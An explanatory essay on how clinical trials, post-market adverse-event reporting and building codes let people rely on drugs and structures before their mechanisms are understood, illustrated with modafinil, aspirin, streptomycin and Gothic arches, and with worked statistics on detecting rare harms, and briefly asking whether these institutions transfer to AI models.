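# Clinical trials, adverse-event reporting and building codes as substitutes for missing theory, and whether they transfer to AI

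## Products that worked before anyone could explain them

Randomized clinical trials, adverse-event reporting and building codes let people rely on a product before anyone can fully explain how it behaves. Trials compare a treatment with an alternative in randomly assigned groups. Reporting systems collect reports of harm once a medicine is on sale, and building codes specify what a structure must contain and withstand. Medicine and construction relied on partial knowledge for most of their history, and in places they still do. Developers of artificial intelligence now sell models whose behaviour they cannot fully predict, so these institutions are an obvious place to look for ways to govern AI. Whether they would work depends on what each one provides in place of an explanation, and on whether AI models share the properties of medicines and buildings that it relies on.

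Modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake, is an ordinary example of a drug that works for unknown reasons. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first approved it in 1998, under the brand name Provigil, and it is now approved for adults who are excessively sleepy because of narcolepsy, sleep apnoea or shift work. Teva's *Highlights of Prescribing Information*, the drug's US label as revised in 2018, includes this sentence under the heading "Mechanism of Action": "The mechanism(s) through which modafinil promotes wakefulness is unknown." A drug's mechanism is the causal process that produces its effect, from the molecule it binds to through what follows. The label that the FDA approved in 2004 contains much the same statement, so the mechanism was still unknown after fourteen more years of use.

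The evidence on how modafinil keeps people awake conflicts. In the test tube it binds to the dopamine transporter, a protein that clears the signalling chemical dopamine from the gaps between nerve cells, and mice engineered to lack the transporter get no wakefulness from the drug. These findings suggest that modafinil works through dopamine. But haloperidol, which blocks dopamine receptors, cancels the wakefulness that amphetamine produces in rats and leaves modafinil's intact.

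The FDA does not require a drug's maker to know its mechanism if the drug is safe and has some efficacy. *Computational analyses of mechanism of action (MoA)* illustrates this with metformin, a diabetes drug whose mechanism is still unclear decades after its first trials. For older drugs, a rule in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, requires the label to state when the mechanism is unknown. Lau and Seifert (2025), in *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA*, classed the mechanism as unclear for 49 of the 583 new drugs that the FDA approved between 2013 and 2023, about 8 per cent, and for 12 of the 424 approved by the European Medicines Agency (EMA).

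Aspirin was used without an explanation for far longer, and on a much larger scale. Felix Hoffmann, a chemist at Bayer, made the first pure sample on 10 August 1897. The company's research director, Heinrich Dreser, tested it on animals, saw that it reduced fever, pain and inflammation, and put it on the market in 1899, according to *Novel Applications of NSAIDs*. *Acetylsalicylic Acid* reports that annual production had reached 25,823 kilograms by 1904. The explanation came in 1971, when the pharmacologist John Vane showed that aspirin stops the body from making prostaglandins, hormone-like substances that contribute to pain and inflammation. When Vane shared the Nobel Prize for this and related work, the Nobel Assembly's *Press release* (1982) described aspirin as the most frequently used drug in the world.

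Even then, the explanation was incomplete. In *The structural basis of aspirin activity*, Loll, Picot and Garavito (1995) used X-ray crystallography to show that a close relative of aspirin disables the enzyme that makes prostaglandins by leaving a small chemical group in the channel to the enzyme's working site. Prostaglandins also protect the stomach from its own acid, so the process that relieves pain can also cause an ulcer. A trial could have counted the ulcers, but chemists needed Vane's finding to suspect that any new drug acting on prostaglandins in the same way might cause them too.

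Modern researchers still often find that a drug works before they can explain why. Of 259 new agents that the FDA approved between 1999 and 2008, 75 were the first of their class, and 50 of those were small molecules, the kind of drug that usually comes as a pill. Researchers found 28 of the 50 by phenotypic screening, which means trying compounds on cells, tissues or animals and keeping whatever has the desired effect. Only 17 came from the target-based approach, in which researchers choose a molecule that they believe matters in the disease and look for something that acts on it, even though the industry was putting most of its effort into that approach at the time. Among the 164 follower drugs, which came after the first in their class, 83 came from the target-based approach and 30 from screening. These figures describe only how the search began. Researchers had assigned a mechanism to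 all 75 first-in-class drugs, including the 28 found by screening.

### Rules of proportion

Builders worked this way for centuries, taking their rules from geometry and from buildings that had stood. Most of the rules were ratios. *Galileo was Wrong* (Huerta, 2006) describes the usual rule for a masonry arch of a given form, which set the thickness at the same fraction of the span whether the arch spanned 10 metres or 100.

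Huerta defends the old proportional rules for masonry by arguing that Galileo's square-cube law applies only where strength is the limit, which it seldom is in masonry. Under that law, doubling every dimension of a structure multiplies its weight by eight but the cross-section that carries the weight by only four. The stress in the material therefore doubles, so large structures should need to be stouter in proportion than small ones. Historians of engineering long dismissed the old rules as unscientific for this reason. But stone bears enormous compression and joints of weak mortar bear almost no tension, so arches fall because of bad shape. Ingenia's *Why ancient cathedrals stand up* gives the modern account, in which an arch stands as long as the internal forces can run from top to bottom without leaving the stone. Enlarging every dimension equally keeps the path of those forces in the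 same relative position within the stone.

So the rule was right, but its users could not have explained why. The explanation relied on theorems that engineers later worked out for steel frames. Angelillo and Huerta Fernández (2018) credit Jacques Heyman's 1966 paper "The stone skeleton" with setting out the theory rigorously and applying it to Gothic buildings. By then, many of the cathedrals were some seven hundred years old.

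But builders can't tell from such a rule where it stops applying. If they carry the fixed ratio over from a stone arch to a long timber or iron beam, where strength does set the limit, Galileo's objection applies and the rule fails. Builders can also keep following a rule after losing whatever understanding came with it. Heyman (2025), in *Some Historical Notes*, finds that in the disputes over how to continue Milan cathedral, builders held to the traditional proportions while the intuitive justification for them was being lost. Copying an existing structure also teaches a builder very little about how close it is to collapse.

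### Degrees of missing theory

These people knew something about their products, but they lacked a theory in the demanding sense of an account good enough to predict how a product behaves in cases nobody has tried. Some were closer to such a theory than others. Gothic masters had a body of geometrical knowledge, which *Geometry and equilibrium* calls a "scientia", and at least one late master, Rodrigo Gil, departed from fixed ratios and made buttresses more slender as buildings grew larger. By the nineteenth century, engineers were calculating arches with statics, the study of forces in balance.

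Drug makers are even further along. Teva cannot explain how modafinil keeps people awake, but it can report that the drug's concentration in the blood peaks two to four hours after a dose, that half of it is gone after about 15 hours, and that the liver clears most of it. The concentration doubled in patients with cirrhosis, so doctors are instructed to halve the dose for patients with severe liver disease. Headache and anxiety become more common as the dose rises, while 400 milligrams a day has shown no consistent benefit over 200. These facts help a doctor treat a patient who resembles nobody in the trials.

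Surgeons have used general anaesthetics since the nineteenth century, starting with ether. According to *Not every drug has its target*, researchers still disagree about whether the drugs act directly on proteins in nerve cells or disturb the fatty membranes around them. Even without a settled explanation, researchers have long been able to predict a compound's potency fairly well from how readily it dissolves in fat, a rule known as the Meyer–Overton correlation.

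Experts can disagree even about whether a drug has been explained. *A comprehensive map of molecular drug targets* (Santos, Ursu and colleagues, 2016) linked 1,578 approved drugs to 893 biological molecules through which they act. One hard case was dronedarone, a heart-rhythm drug approved in 2009 with a label that described its mechanism as unknown. One database listed a single potassium channel as its target, while another listed 18 proteins and marked the role of each as unknown.

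"Intellectual debt" is what accumulates when people use an answer before they understand it. The term is modelled on technical debt, the programmer's name for quick fixes that save time now and make a system harder to change later. The explanation may come within a few years, after most of a century, as with aspirin, or never. Using an answer without an explanation is often sensible, as when a drug saves lives but its mechanism is unknown. One problem that emerges later is interactions between drugs. The 1,578 drugs that Santos and colleagues mapped form about 1.24 million pairs, not counting combinations of three, and no programme of trials will cover them all. Partial theory makes the problem manageable. Modafinil stimulates a family of liver enzymes that break down many other medicines, so its label can warn about the whole group, including contraceptive pills, without a separate trial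 for each.

The debt can also build up when systems interact. In 2011 two booksellers on Amazon were using formulas to price the same book on fly genetics. One charged 99.83 per cent of the other's price, and the other charged 127.059 per cent of the first's. Each formula made sense alone, but together they raised the price by about 27 per cent with each round of updates, and the cheaper copy passed $1.7 million.

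### What "acceptably safe" means

Nobody has shown modafinil or aspirin to be harmless. A product is acceptably safe when its risks are tolerable in view of its benefits, and competent people can judge that differently. Roxadustat, a drug for anaemia in chronic kidney failure, carries a risk of blood clots. Lau and Seifert recount that the EMA recognized the risk in 2021, found the balance favourable anyway, and required a risk-management plan and regular safety updates. The FDA turned the drug down and wanted more trials. One of the companies behind roxadustat had also weakened the case for it by altering its analysis after the fact in a way that made the results look better.

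The agencies' roles were reversed for aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that the FDA approved and the EMA refused. In this case the drug's action was fairly clear, since it removes deposits of a protein called amyloid from the brain. Because few treatments existed, the FDA accepted amyloid removal as a stand-in for benefit to patients and required a later trial to confirm that benefit. The EMA saw too little evidence that removing amyloid improved patients' condition, and it worried about abnormalities on brain scans. Knowing that the drug removed amyloid was not enough to establish whether patients would be better off, which is one reason regulators put so much weight on outcomes.

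### What the three institutions add

Randomized trials add a controlled comparison. In the pooled modafinil trials, 34 per cent of people on the drug reported headaches, compared with 23 per cent of those on placebo. Because people were assigned at random, the groups should differ systematically only in the treatment, so the best estimate of the drug's own contribution is the gap of 11 percentage points. The evidence of benefit comes from the same kind of comparison. Two nine-week trials randomly assigned 558 people with narcolepsy to modafinil or placebo and measured, among other things, how long they could stay awake when they tried to. Researchers could interpret the results without settling the argument about dopamine.

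Adverse-event reporting adds monitoring after a product is released. An adverse event is a harm that occurs after someone uses a product, whether or not the product caused it. Teva had safety data on more than 3,500 patients, but some of the worst skin reactions affect only one or two people per million in the general population each year. Doctors around the world later reported such reactions in people taking modafinil, at a rate above that background even though many cases go unreported. Under the current label, patients should stop taking the drug at the first sign of a rash unless something else clearly explains it. The reports can't provide a reliable frequency because they come "from a population of uncertain size", according to the FDA's copy of the label.

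Building codes add safety margins and rules for achieving them. A designer starts from loads specified in the code, makes the structure stronger than those loads require (the ratio of actual to required strength is the factor of safety), uses approved materials and details, and has the work inspected. The extra strength is meant to cover whatever the calculation left out, such as a poor batch of concrete or a heavier crowd than planned. Gothic proportions presumably provided extra strength too, but no Gothic master could have calculated how much.

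### The sense in which AI lacks a theory

A general-purpose AI model can do many kinds of task, and companies build it into many products. The best-known kind is the large language model, the technology behind chatbots. In one respect its makers know far more about it than Bayer knew about aspirin, because they wrote the training procedure and can inspect every one of the billions of numbers it adjusts. The procedure changes these numbers step by step so that the model gets better at predicting text, and further training favours answers that people or automatic checks have rated highly. But the makers cannot derive from the procedure what the model will do with a request that nobody has tried.

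Ignorance about AI is also a matter of degree. Developers can predict quite well how a model's average error in predicting text will fall as they add data and computing power. Much like the Meyer–Overton rule, this forecast is useful but doesn't predict what a model will do in a particular case. Google's engineers knew exactly how they had built Inception, an earlier and much narrower system that classified images, and it was very accurate on ordinary photographs. Students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology then altered the pixels of a cat picture so slightly that it looked unchanged, and Inception classified it as guacamole with complete confidence. They also painted a 3D-printed turtle so that Inception labelled it a rifle from every angle, although any person would recognize it as a turtle.

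## How randomized trials replace knowledge of mechanism

A patient who takes a new drug and recovers might have recovered anyway. A doctor can't judge the drug by observing how the same patient would have fared without it over the same weeks. Comparing treated patients with untreated ones helps only if the two groups would have fared alike without the drug. Often they wouldn't have, because doctors choose whom to treat.

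A little algebra shows where the trouble lies. Let Y₁ be a patient's outcome with the drug and Y₀ the outcome without it. Then, in averages:

observed difference = (Y₁ − Y₀ among the treated) + (Y₀ among the treated − Y₀ among the untreated)

The difference in average outcomes between patients who took a drug and patients who didn't is the sum of the drug's effect on those who took it and the gap that would have separated the two groups if nobody had taken it. A researcher who understood the disease completely could estimate that gap and subtract it. Random assignment removes the need for this understanding. Because it doesn't depend on a patient's age, genes or severity of illness, the gap averages zero over many repetitions, even for factors nobody has thought of. Statisticians call this balance in expectation, and it lets a trial support a causal claim about a drug when nobody knows how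 the drug works.

### Streptomycin, 1948

Britain's Medical Research Council published the best-known early randomized trial in the *British Medical Journal* in 1948. It tested streptomycin, a new antibiotic, as a treatment for tuberculosis. Britain had too little of the drug to treat everyone, and its effect was hard to judge because some patients improve with rest alone. The researchers enrolled 107 people, mostly in their teens and twenties, whose disease was advancing in both lungs and who were unsuitable for the usual surgical treatment. They randomly assigned 55 to streptomycin with bed rest and 52 to bed rest alone.

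The statistician Austin Bradford Hill drew up the treatment assignments from random numbers and sealed them in numbered envelopes. Staff opened an envelope only after a panel had accepted the patient. Without this practice, called concealed allocation, randomization does little to prevent bias, because a doctor who knows that the next place is for bed rest alone can make a very sick patient wait for the one after.

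Bias can also enter after assignment, if patients or doctors behave differently because they know who is getting the drug. Blinding keeps that knowledge from them, usually with a placebo. Hill's colleagues decided against a placebo because it would have meant four dummy injections a day for months. Instead, they blinded the specialists who read the chest X-rays to each patient's group, since reading X-rays, unlike recording deaths, required judgement.

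After six months, 4 of the 55 streptomycin patients (7 per cent) and 14 of the 52 others (27 per cent) had died. A significance test calculates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least this extreme. If the drug did nothing, the same 18 people would have died whichever group they were assigned to. Dividing the 107 patients at random would then put four or fewer of those 18 in the streptomycin group about 6 times in 1,000. Including splits at least as unlikely in the other direction raises the figure to about 9 in 1,000. By convention, researchers treat a result as significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5 per cent of the time.

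The calculation is valid only if the researchers chose the outcome beforehand. If they test a useless drug on 20 independent outcomes, the chance that at least one is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. This is why researchers now register a trial's main outcome and analysis in advance, and why the altered analysis of roxadustat counted against the drug.

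The argument did not depend on knowing how streptomycin kills bacteria. Biologists worked out only later that it disrupts the ribosome, the part of the cell that builds proteins. By the end of a year, 12 of the streptomycin patients had died, compared with 24 of the others, but many streptomycin patients who had improved at first were getting worse. Laboratory tests explained the relapses by showing that the bacteria had become resistant. The death counts alone would not have suggested adding a second drug, but the resistance finding led the council to try one, which made resistance much less common.

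### When the theory was wrong

By the 1980s cardiologists had what looked like a good theory of sudden death after a heart attack. Survivors whose hearts produced many extra beats were more likely to die suddenly. The extra beats could plausibly set off a fatal rhythm, and several drugs suppressed them. Doctors were already prescribing these drugs widely, and some thought it unethical to give patients a placebo instead.

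The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested the theory under unusually favourable conditions, because it randomized only patients whose extra beats a drug had already suppressed. The investigators first gave each patient a drug, then randomly assigned those who responded to keep taking it or switch to a placebo.

Echt and colleagues reported the results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1991. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on a drug died (8.3 per cent), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5 per cent), or roughly one extra death for every 21 people treated. Most of the extra deaths were from disturbed rhythm or cardiac arrest, which the drugs were meant to prevent, with 43 such deaths on the drugs and 16 on placebo. The investigators had stopped this part of the trial early, in 1989. They continued with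 a third drug, moricizine, and stopped that too when 17 of 665 patients died in the first two weeks of treatment, compared with 3 of 660 in the comparison group.

Extra heartbeats did predict death, and the drugs did suppress them, but it did not follow that suppressing the beats would prevent the deaths. Cardiologists now think that such drugs can themselves cause the dangerous rhythms by slowing electrical signals through damaged heart muscle.

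Doctors treating individual patients had little chance of noticing that flecainide was causing deaths. People who have had heart attacks sometimes die suddenly, and a death caused by flecainide looked just like one it had failed to prevent. Only the placebo group showed how many deaths to expect without the drug.

### How trials became a legal gate

American law came to require trials after two disasters. In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted to sell sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, as a liquid. Its chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a sweet-tasting poison, and the company checked the flavour, appearance and smell but not the toxicity. More than 100 people died, many of them children. No law required Massengill to test the product for safety. The FDA seized it on the legal ground that it was mislabelled, because the word "elixir" implied that it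 contained alcohol and it had none.

The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required manufacturers to give the FDA evidence of safety before selling a new drug. If the agency did not object within a set period, normally 60 days, the company could sell the drug. The law did not require evidence that the drug worked.

In 1962, after thalidomide, a sedative sold mainly outside the United States, had caused severe birth defects, Congress amended the drug law to require "substantial evidence" of effectiveness from "adequate and well-controlled investigations". Companies also had to wait for the FDA's approval before selling a drug. The FDA then reviewed the drugs it had allowed onto the market since 1938 on evidence of safety alone, and by 1984 it had found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. Doctors had been prescribing many of these ineffective drugs for decades, so long use had been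 a poor guide to whether a drug worked.

The statute does not mention randomization. Later regulations accept several kinds of comparison, including comparison with the known course of the disease in earlier patients. Randomized trials became the norm because their results are open to fewer objections than those of the alternatives.

Companies now usually test a drug in three phases. Phase I tests for tolerable doses and obvious harms in a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers. Phase II tests whether the drug seems to work, and at what dose, in perhaps a few hundred patients. Phase III compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment, typically in several hundred to several thousand patients, and supplies most of the evidence for approval. Teslo's *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* describes the early phases as trials for learning and phase III as validation. Only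 about 10 per cent of the drugs that enter phase I eventually succeed. At phase III the success rate is about 58 per cent. The rest fail despite having a rationale, animal results and early human data behind them, which gives a fair idea of how far partial theory falls short of a trial.

Requiring approval before sale has also produced theory about how drugs work. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) repeats an argument by the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski that little was known about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. The claim is a little too strong, since an academic pharmacologist explained how aspirin works, but a company that needs the FDA's permission to sell a drug has a strong reason to do the research. The institute also finds that the agency's power drops significantly once a drug is on the market.

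### Whether the result travels

A trial can establish that a drug helped the people in it, but doctors want to know whether it will help somebody else. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright has argued for years that randomization contributes nothing to answering that question. In *Are RCTs the Gold Standard?* (2007), she grants that an ideal trial proves its conclusion almost as a deduction does, but the conclusion is only that the treatment caused the outcome in at least some members of the population studied, under the conditions of the trial. To apply it elsewhere, we need to know which other factors the treatment relies on and whether they are present there.

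*Evidence-Based Policy* (2012), by Cartwright and Jeremy Hardie, illustrates the point with class sizes. In the 1980s an experiment in Tennessee assigned pupils at random to small or ordinary classes, and those in small classes did better. California cut class sizes across the state in 1996, with disappointing results. The Tennessee result was sound, but it depended on the schools in the experiment having enough rooms and qualified teachers. California's policy created a shortage of both by suddenly requiring thousands more, and the state hired many teachers without full credentials.

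John Worrall, another philosopher of science, gives the example of benoxaprofen, an arthritis drug that did well in trials on people aged 18 to 65. Many arthritis patients are older than that, and the drug left the market in 1982 after elderly patients died of liver and kidney failure.

Worrall also disputes the idea that randomization makes the groups equal. In *Why There's No Cause to Randomize* (2007), he points out that it balances them only on average over endless repetitions, while researchers run a trial once. So many factors might affect the outcome that some will almost certainly differ between the groups in any single trial. Worrall thinks the real benefit of randomizing is that it stops doctors from steering patients into one group, which researchers could also prevent in other ways.

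The statistician Stephen Senn answered this in *Seven Myths of Randomisation in Clinical Trials* (2013). A trial doesn't need to balance every factor between the groups, because only the factors' combined effect on the outcome matters, and the significance test already allows for that. The streptomycin calculation, for instance, included every possible assignment in which most of the patients bound to die fell into one group by chance. Senn's argument is the stronger one, but it applies only to the people in the trial and doesn't solve Cartwright's problem.

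### Whether a causal claim needs a mechanism

Federica Russo and Jon Williamson raise a more basic objection in *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences* (2007). They argue that establishing a causal claim in medicine normally takes evidence both that the cause changes how often the effect occurs and that some mechanism links them. Philosophers call this the Russo–Williamson thesis.

Even people who say they rely on trials alone use beliefs about mechanism to decide which results to take seriously. For a trial published in the *British Medical Journal* in 2001, Leonard Leibovici took the records of 3,393 patients who had been in hospital with bloodstream infections between 1990 and 1996, divided them at random in 2000, and had someone pray for one group. That group turned out to have had significantly shorter fevers and hospital stays, years before the prayer. The randomization was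 sound, but hardly anyone concluded that prayer works backwards in time, because no known process could do that and a fluke is far more likely.

Defenders of evidence-based medicine, the movement that ranks randomized trials above expert opinion and physiological reasoning, concede that such reasoning has some value. Their founding statement, which a working group published in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 1992, denied only that it is *sufficient* ground for a clinical decision. Jeremy Howick, a defender of the movement, argues in *The Philosophy of Evidence-Based Medicine* (2011) that reasoning from mechanism can add support when the chain of steps is well understood, but that it seldom is. The heart-rhythm drugs are a standard example of this problem. Doctors have also used many effective treatments without knowing the mechanism, as they did with aspirin before 1971.

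In 2011, Phyllis Illari distinguished knowing that a mechanism exists from knowing what it is, which narrows the dispute considerably. If the thesis requires only evidence that some mechanism is at work, a large, well-run and repeated trial can itself provide it. The thesis then allows a regulator to approve modafinil, whose effect on wakefulness is well attested and biologically unsurprising, and still dismiss retroactive prayer.

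Howick, Paul Glasziou and Jeffrey Aronson replied to Cartwright in 2013 that mechanisms are also an unreliable guide to whether a result will hold in new patients. A doctor who relies on a mechanism must understand it well and know that it works the same way in those patients, which is often what is in doubt. Trialists prefer to enrol a wide range of people in the first place. ISIS-2, which reported in 1988, tested aspirin on 17,187 people with suspected heart attacks in 417 hospitals. Aspirin reduced deaths from heart and blood-vessel disease over five weeks from 11.8 to 9.4 per cent.

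The trial's investigators also warned against dividing such results too finely. When they grouped patients by star sign, aspirin appeared to do slight harm to those born under Gemini or Libra. Doctors can ignore that result only because they know astrology is a bad theory. If the same pattern had appeared in people with diabetes, doctors would have needed some idea of how aspirin works, or another trial, to interpret it.

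### The theory that trials rely on

Drug developers use partial theory to choose the first human dose, long before they randomize patients. In guidance from 2005, the FDA suggests finding the highest dose that does no apparent harm to an animal, converting it to a human equivalent by body surface area, and dividing by at least 10. If rats tolerate 50 milligrams per kilogram, dividing by about 6.2 gives a human equivalent of 8 milligrams per kilogram, and dividing by 10 gives a first dose of 0.8 milligrams per kilogram. The method depends on the assumption that rats and people respond alike at equivalent doses, and the factor of 10 allows for some error in that assumption.

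Animal tests sometimes overestimate the safe human dose by a wide margin. In London in 2006, six healthy men received TGN1412, an antibody designed to stimulate immune cells, at one five-hundredth of the dose that monkeys had tolerated. All six suffered organ failure but survived. Investigators later found that certain human immune cells carry the antibody's target, while the matching cells in monkeys don't. European regulators then advised developers of high-risk drugs to consider starting from the smallest dose expected to have any biological effect. Estimating that dose takes more knowledge of the drug's mechanism than scaling down the dose that animals tolerated.

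Theory predicts much better when an animal closely resembles people in the relevant respect. Rats without ovaries lose bone much as women do after the menopause, and Teslo reports that osteoporosis drugs succeed in phase III about 84 per cent of the time. Companies must still run the trials, because even a good rat model doesn't measure fractures in people. Fractures are infrequent, so the trials typically follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years.

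Researchers also use theory to decide who takes part. They exclude people they expect the drug to harm, such as patients with failing kidneys if the kidneys clear the drug, and often people whose other illnesses would make the results harder to interpret. The trial therefore doesn't test the theory behind these exclusions, and doctors may later prescribe the drug to patients like those excluded.

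### Plausible mechanism in place of a large trial

Some diseases are so rare that no trial could enrol enough patients. An infant called Baby KJ was born with a severe deficiency of CPS1, an enzyme the body needs to clear ammonia. In 2025 doctors treated him with a gene editor built to correct his particular mutation. The law firm Katten notes that the FDA authorized this single-patient use within a week, and that he received three doses. Afterwards he tolerated more protein and needed less medication. His doctors judged a liver biopsy too risky, so they inferred from his condition that the edit had worked.

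In *FDA's New Plausible Mechanism Pathway*, Prasad and Makary (2025), then a senior FDA official and the FDA commissioner, proposed a route to approval for treatments of this kind. The agency followed in February 2026 with draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of the Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026), which covers cases where only a limited number of patients can supply clinical evidence. According to the summary in European Pharmaceutical Review, a developer should identify the abnormality that causes the disease, show that the therapy acts on it or on a closely related pathway, and confirm that the drug or edit reached its target. The developer also needs good records of how the disease progresses in untreated patients, and needs to show an improvement in symptoms, the course of the disease or an established biomarker.

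The framework does not change the legal standard. A developer still needs at least one adequate and well-controlled study plus confirmatory evidence, according to Ropes & Gray (2026), another law firm. But the first study in humans can now be the main evidence, and it can compare patients with their own earlier condition, provided that doctors know what would have happened without treatment. Researchers then estimate Y₀, in the algebra above, from knowledge of the disease, whereas a randomized trial would have measured it in a control group.

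Whether knowledge of mechanism can safely replace a randomized trial depends on how good that knowledge is. In a disease caused by one broken gene, the causal chain is short and the untreated course can be very predictable, so a marked recovery is hard to attribute to chance. The cardiologists of the 1980s had only a correlation between extra heartbeats and death. The framework is weakest when a developer relies on a biomarker and no patient visibly improves, because that reasoning is close to the cardiologists'. Treating a handful of patients also reveals little about side effects, such as edits at the wrong place in the genome.

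The more common complaint so far is that the route is too narrow. Patient groups quoted by Friends of Cancer Research want it to include treatments that only slow a disease, as well as those that bring dramatic improvement. RAPS reports that the National Organization for Rare Disorders doubts the FDA will accept untreated patients' histories as a comparison. One reason for doubt, according to Ropes & Gray, is that the agency had recently turned down several rare-disease therapies and asked for conventional randomized trials.

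The FDA published the guidance as a draft with non-binding recommendations. On 27 October it issued a companion draft, *Individualized Human Genome Editing Products* (2026), and took comments until 27 November. *FDA unveils guidance for 'plug and play' gene therapies* (Jensen, 2026) describes that plan as a framework for approving therapies that help different subsets of patients with the same disease.

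Evidence of mechanism may also come to matter more for common diseases. Arnold & Porter (2026) report that Makary and Prasad announced in February that the FDA would by default ask for one adequate trial with confirmatory evidence, instead of the traditional two trials. At the usual significance threshold, a useless drug has about a 1 in 40 chance of looking beneficial in one trial, and about a 1 in 1,600 chance of doing so in two independent trials. The confirmatory evidence, which can include evidence of mechanism, has to replace the protection against false positives that the second trial provided.

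## Why trials miss rare and delayed harms

Companies size their trials to measure a drug's benefits. Two FDA statisticians, Levin and Soukup (2024), note in *Statistical Considerations for Premarketing Risk Assessment* that trials are not usually large enough to evaluate risks. A useful drug helps many of the people who take it, but a serious harm may affect only one in several thousand. Modafinil's narcolepsy trials included 558 people, which was enough to measure wakefulness but far too few to reveal the drug's rare skin reactions.

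### What a clean trial rules out

Suppose n patients take a drug and none of them suffers a particular harm. If each patient's risk is p, the chance that all n escape is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest risk that is still reasonably compatible with the clean result, set that chance to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np is about 3, and

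p ≈ 3/n

If 1,500 patients take a drug and none suffers a particular harm, the 95 per cent upper bound on the risk of that harm is 1 in 500. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the bound is three divided by the number of patients. The same arithmetic applies to any series of tests without a failure, including tests of an AI model.

Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, trace the rule to Hanley and Lippman-Hand's 1983 paper "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" They also point out that the bound is a worst case and the most likely risk is much closer to zero. Their formula for a best estimate, 2/(5n), gives a risk of 1 in 3,750 for the same 1,500 patients.

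The derivation multiplies the patients' chances together, which is correct only if their outcomes are independent. Suppose a contaminated batch harms everyone who receives it, and the 1,500 patients took pills from five batches. For this harm, the trial has a sample of five, and even if all five batches were clean, up to 45 per cent of all batches could still be contaminated.

The patients must also be representative of later users, and somebody has to recognize the harm. If doctors notice only half the cases, the bound doubles to 6/n. The FDA's *Premarketing Risk Assessment* (2005) gives the example of antidepressants, many of which affect sexual function. Patients don't readily report such effects, so the agency recommends questionnaires that ask about them directly.

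### How many patients regulators expect

Regulators and drug companies from the United States, Europe and Japan set up the International Conference on Harmonisation (ICH) to align their requirements. Its guideline ICH E1 is the standard one on how many people should take a drug before approval. The FDA published it in the United States as *The Extent of Population Exposure Required to Assess Clinical Safety for Drugs* (1995), and the EMA's *ICH E1 Population exposure* page still lists it as current. The guideline covers drugs taken for more than six months for conditions that are not life-threatening.

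Under the guideline, about 1,500 people would take the drug in total, 300 to 600 of them for six months and 100 for a year. According to the guideline, if none of those 100 has a serious reaction, the true one-year risk is probably no more than 3 per cent, which is the rule of three with n = 100. The guideline also says that trials are not expected to characterize harms rarer than about 1 in 1,000.

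| True risk of a reaction | Chance of at least one case among 1,500 patients | Expected cases among a million users |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | over 99.9% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 78% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 14% | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.5% | 10 |

If a reaction affects 1 patient in 10,000, the chance of at least one case in a trial of 1,500 patients is 1 − 0.9999¹⁵⁰⁰, or 14 per cent. Investigators might put a single case down to bad luck, and the chance of seeing two or more is only 1 per cent. Yet if a million people go on to take the drug, about 100 will have the reaction. A company would need to treat 30,000 patients to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one case.

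Requiring 30,000 patients for every drug would delay all the drugs that have no such reaction, and a risk of 1 in 10,000 hardly matters to someone with a fatal disease. Regulators therefore vary the number. The FDA usually accepts smaller trials for life-threatening diseases and suggests larger ones for products that healthy people take, such as preventive vaccines. ICH E1 also allows for larger trials when animal studies or related drugs point to a specific danger, though this helps only with dangers that somebody already suspects. Such a warning led the makers of later rotavirus vaccines to run very large trials.

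Many trials are smaller than the guideline's total might suggest. Most of the pivotal trials behind approvals had fewer than 1,000 patients and lasted six months or less, according to earlier work by Yale researchers cited in Scientific American's *Nearly 1 In 3 Recent FDA Drug Approvals*. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Narayan, Irvin and colleagues, 2026) also found that the number of studies behind each new drug has been falling since 2016.

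### Harms that also happen without the drug

The arithmetic so far is based on the assumption that one case is enough to raise the alarm. That is roughly true of severe liver injury or aplastic anaemia, in which the bone marrow stops making blood cells. These conditions so rarely arise on their own that the FDA treats a well-documented case with no other likely explanation as a warning, whether or not the trial had a control group. But some patients would have had a heart attack anyway, so for heart attacks researchers have to detect an increase over the background rate, the rate among people who do not take the drug.

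The usual formula for the number of patients needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

Here p₀ is the background risk and p₁ is the risk on the drug. The 1.96 corresponds to the conventional 5 per cent threshold for significance, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, called its power.

A drug might cause one extra heart attack a year for every 1,000 people who take it. If nobody had heart attacks otherwise, treating about 1,600 people for a year would give an 80 per cent chance of seeing at least one. But if 1 per cent of these patients have a heart attack each year anyway, p₀ is 0.010 and p₁ is 0.011, and the formula gives about 163,000 people in each group. In a trial with 1,500 people per group, researchers would expect 15 heart attacks without the drug and 16.5 with it, and chance alone produces much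 larger gaps.

Large effects on common harms take far fewer patients to detect. Using a slightly less strict version of the formula, *Pharmacist-led remote follow-up service for non-metastatic breast cancer patients* needed only 71 patients per group to detect a fall in severe drug reactions from 50 to 30 per cent. Hammad, Davis and Afsar (2024), in *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, say that a higher background rate can increase a study's power, which is right if the drug multiplies the background risk by a fixed factor. Detecting a doubling of a 1 per cent risk takes about 2,300 patients per group, but a drug that doubles it causes ten extra cases per 1,000 people. The heart-rhythm trial of the 1980s could detect the harm from its drugs with about 1,500 patients because they more than doubled a death rate that was already 3.5 per cent. A small increase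 in a common harm is hard to detect, but it can still mean thousands of extra cases if the drug is popular, as the painkiller rofecoxib was.

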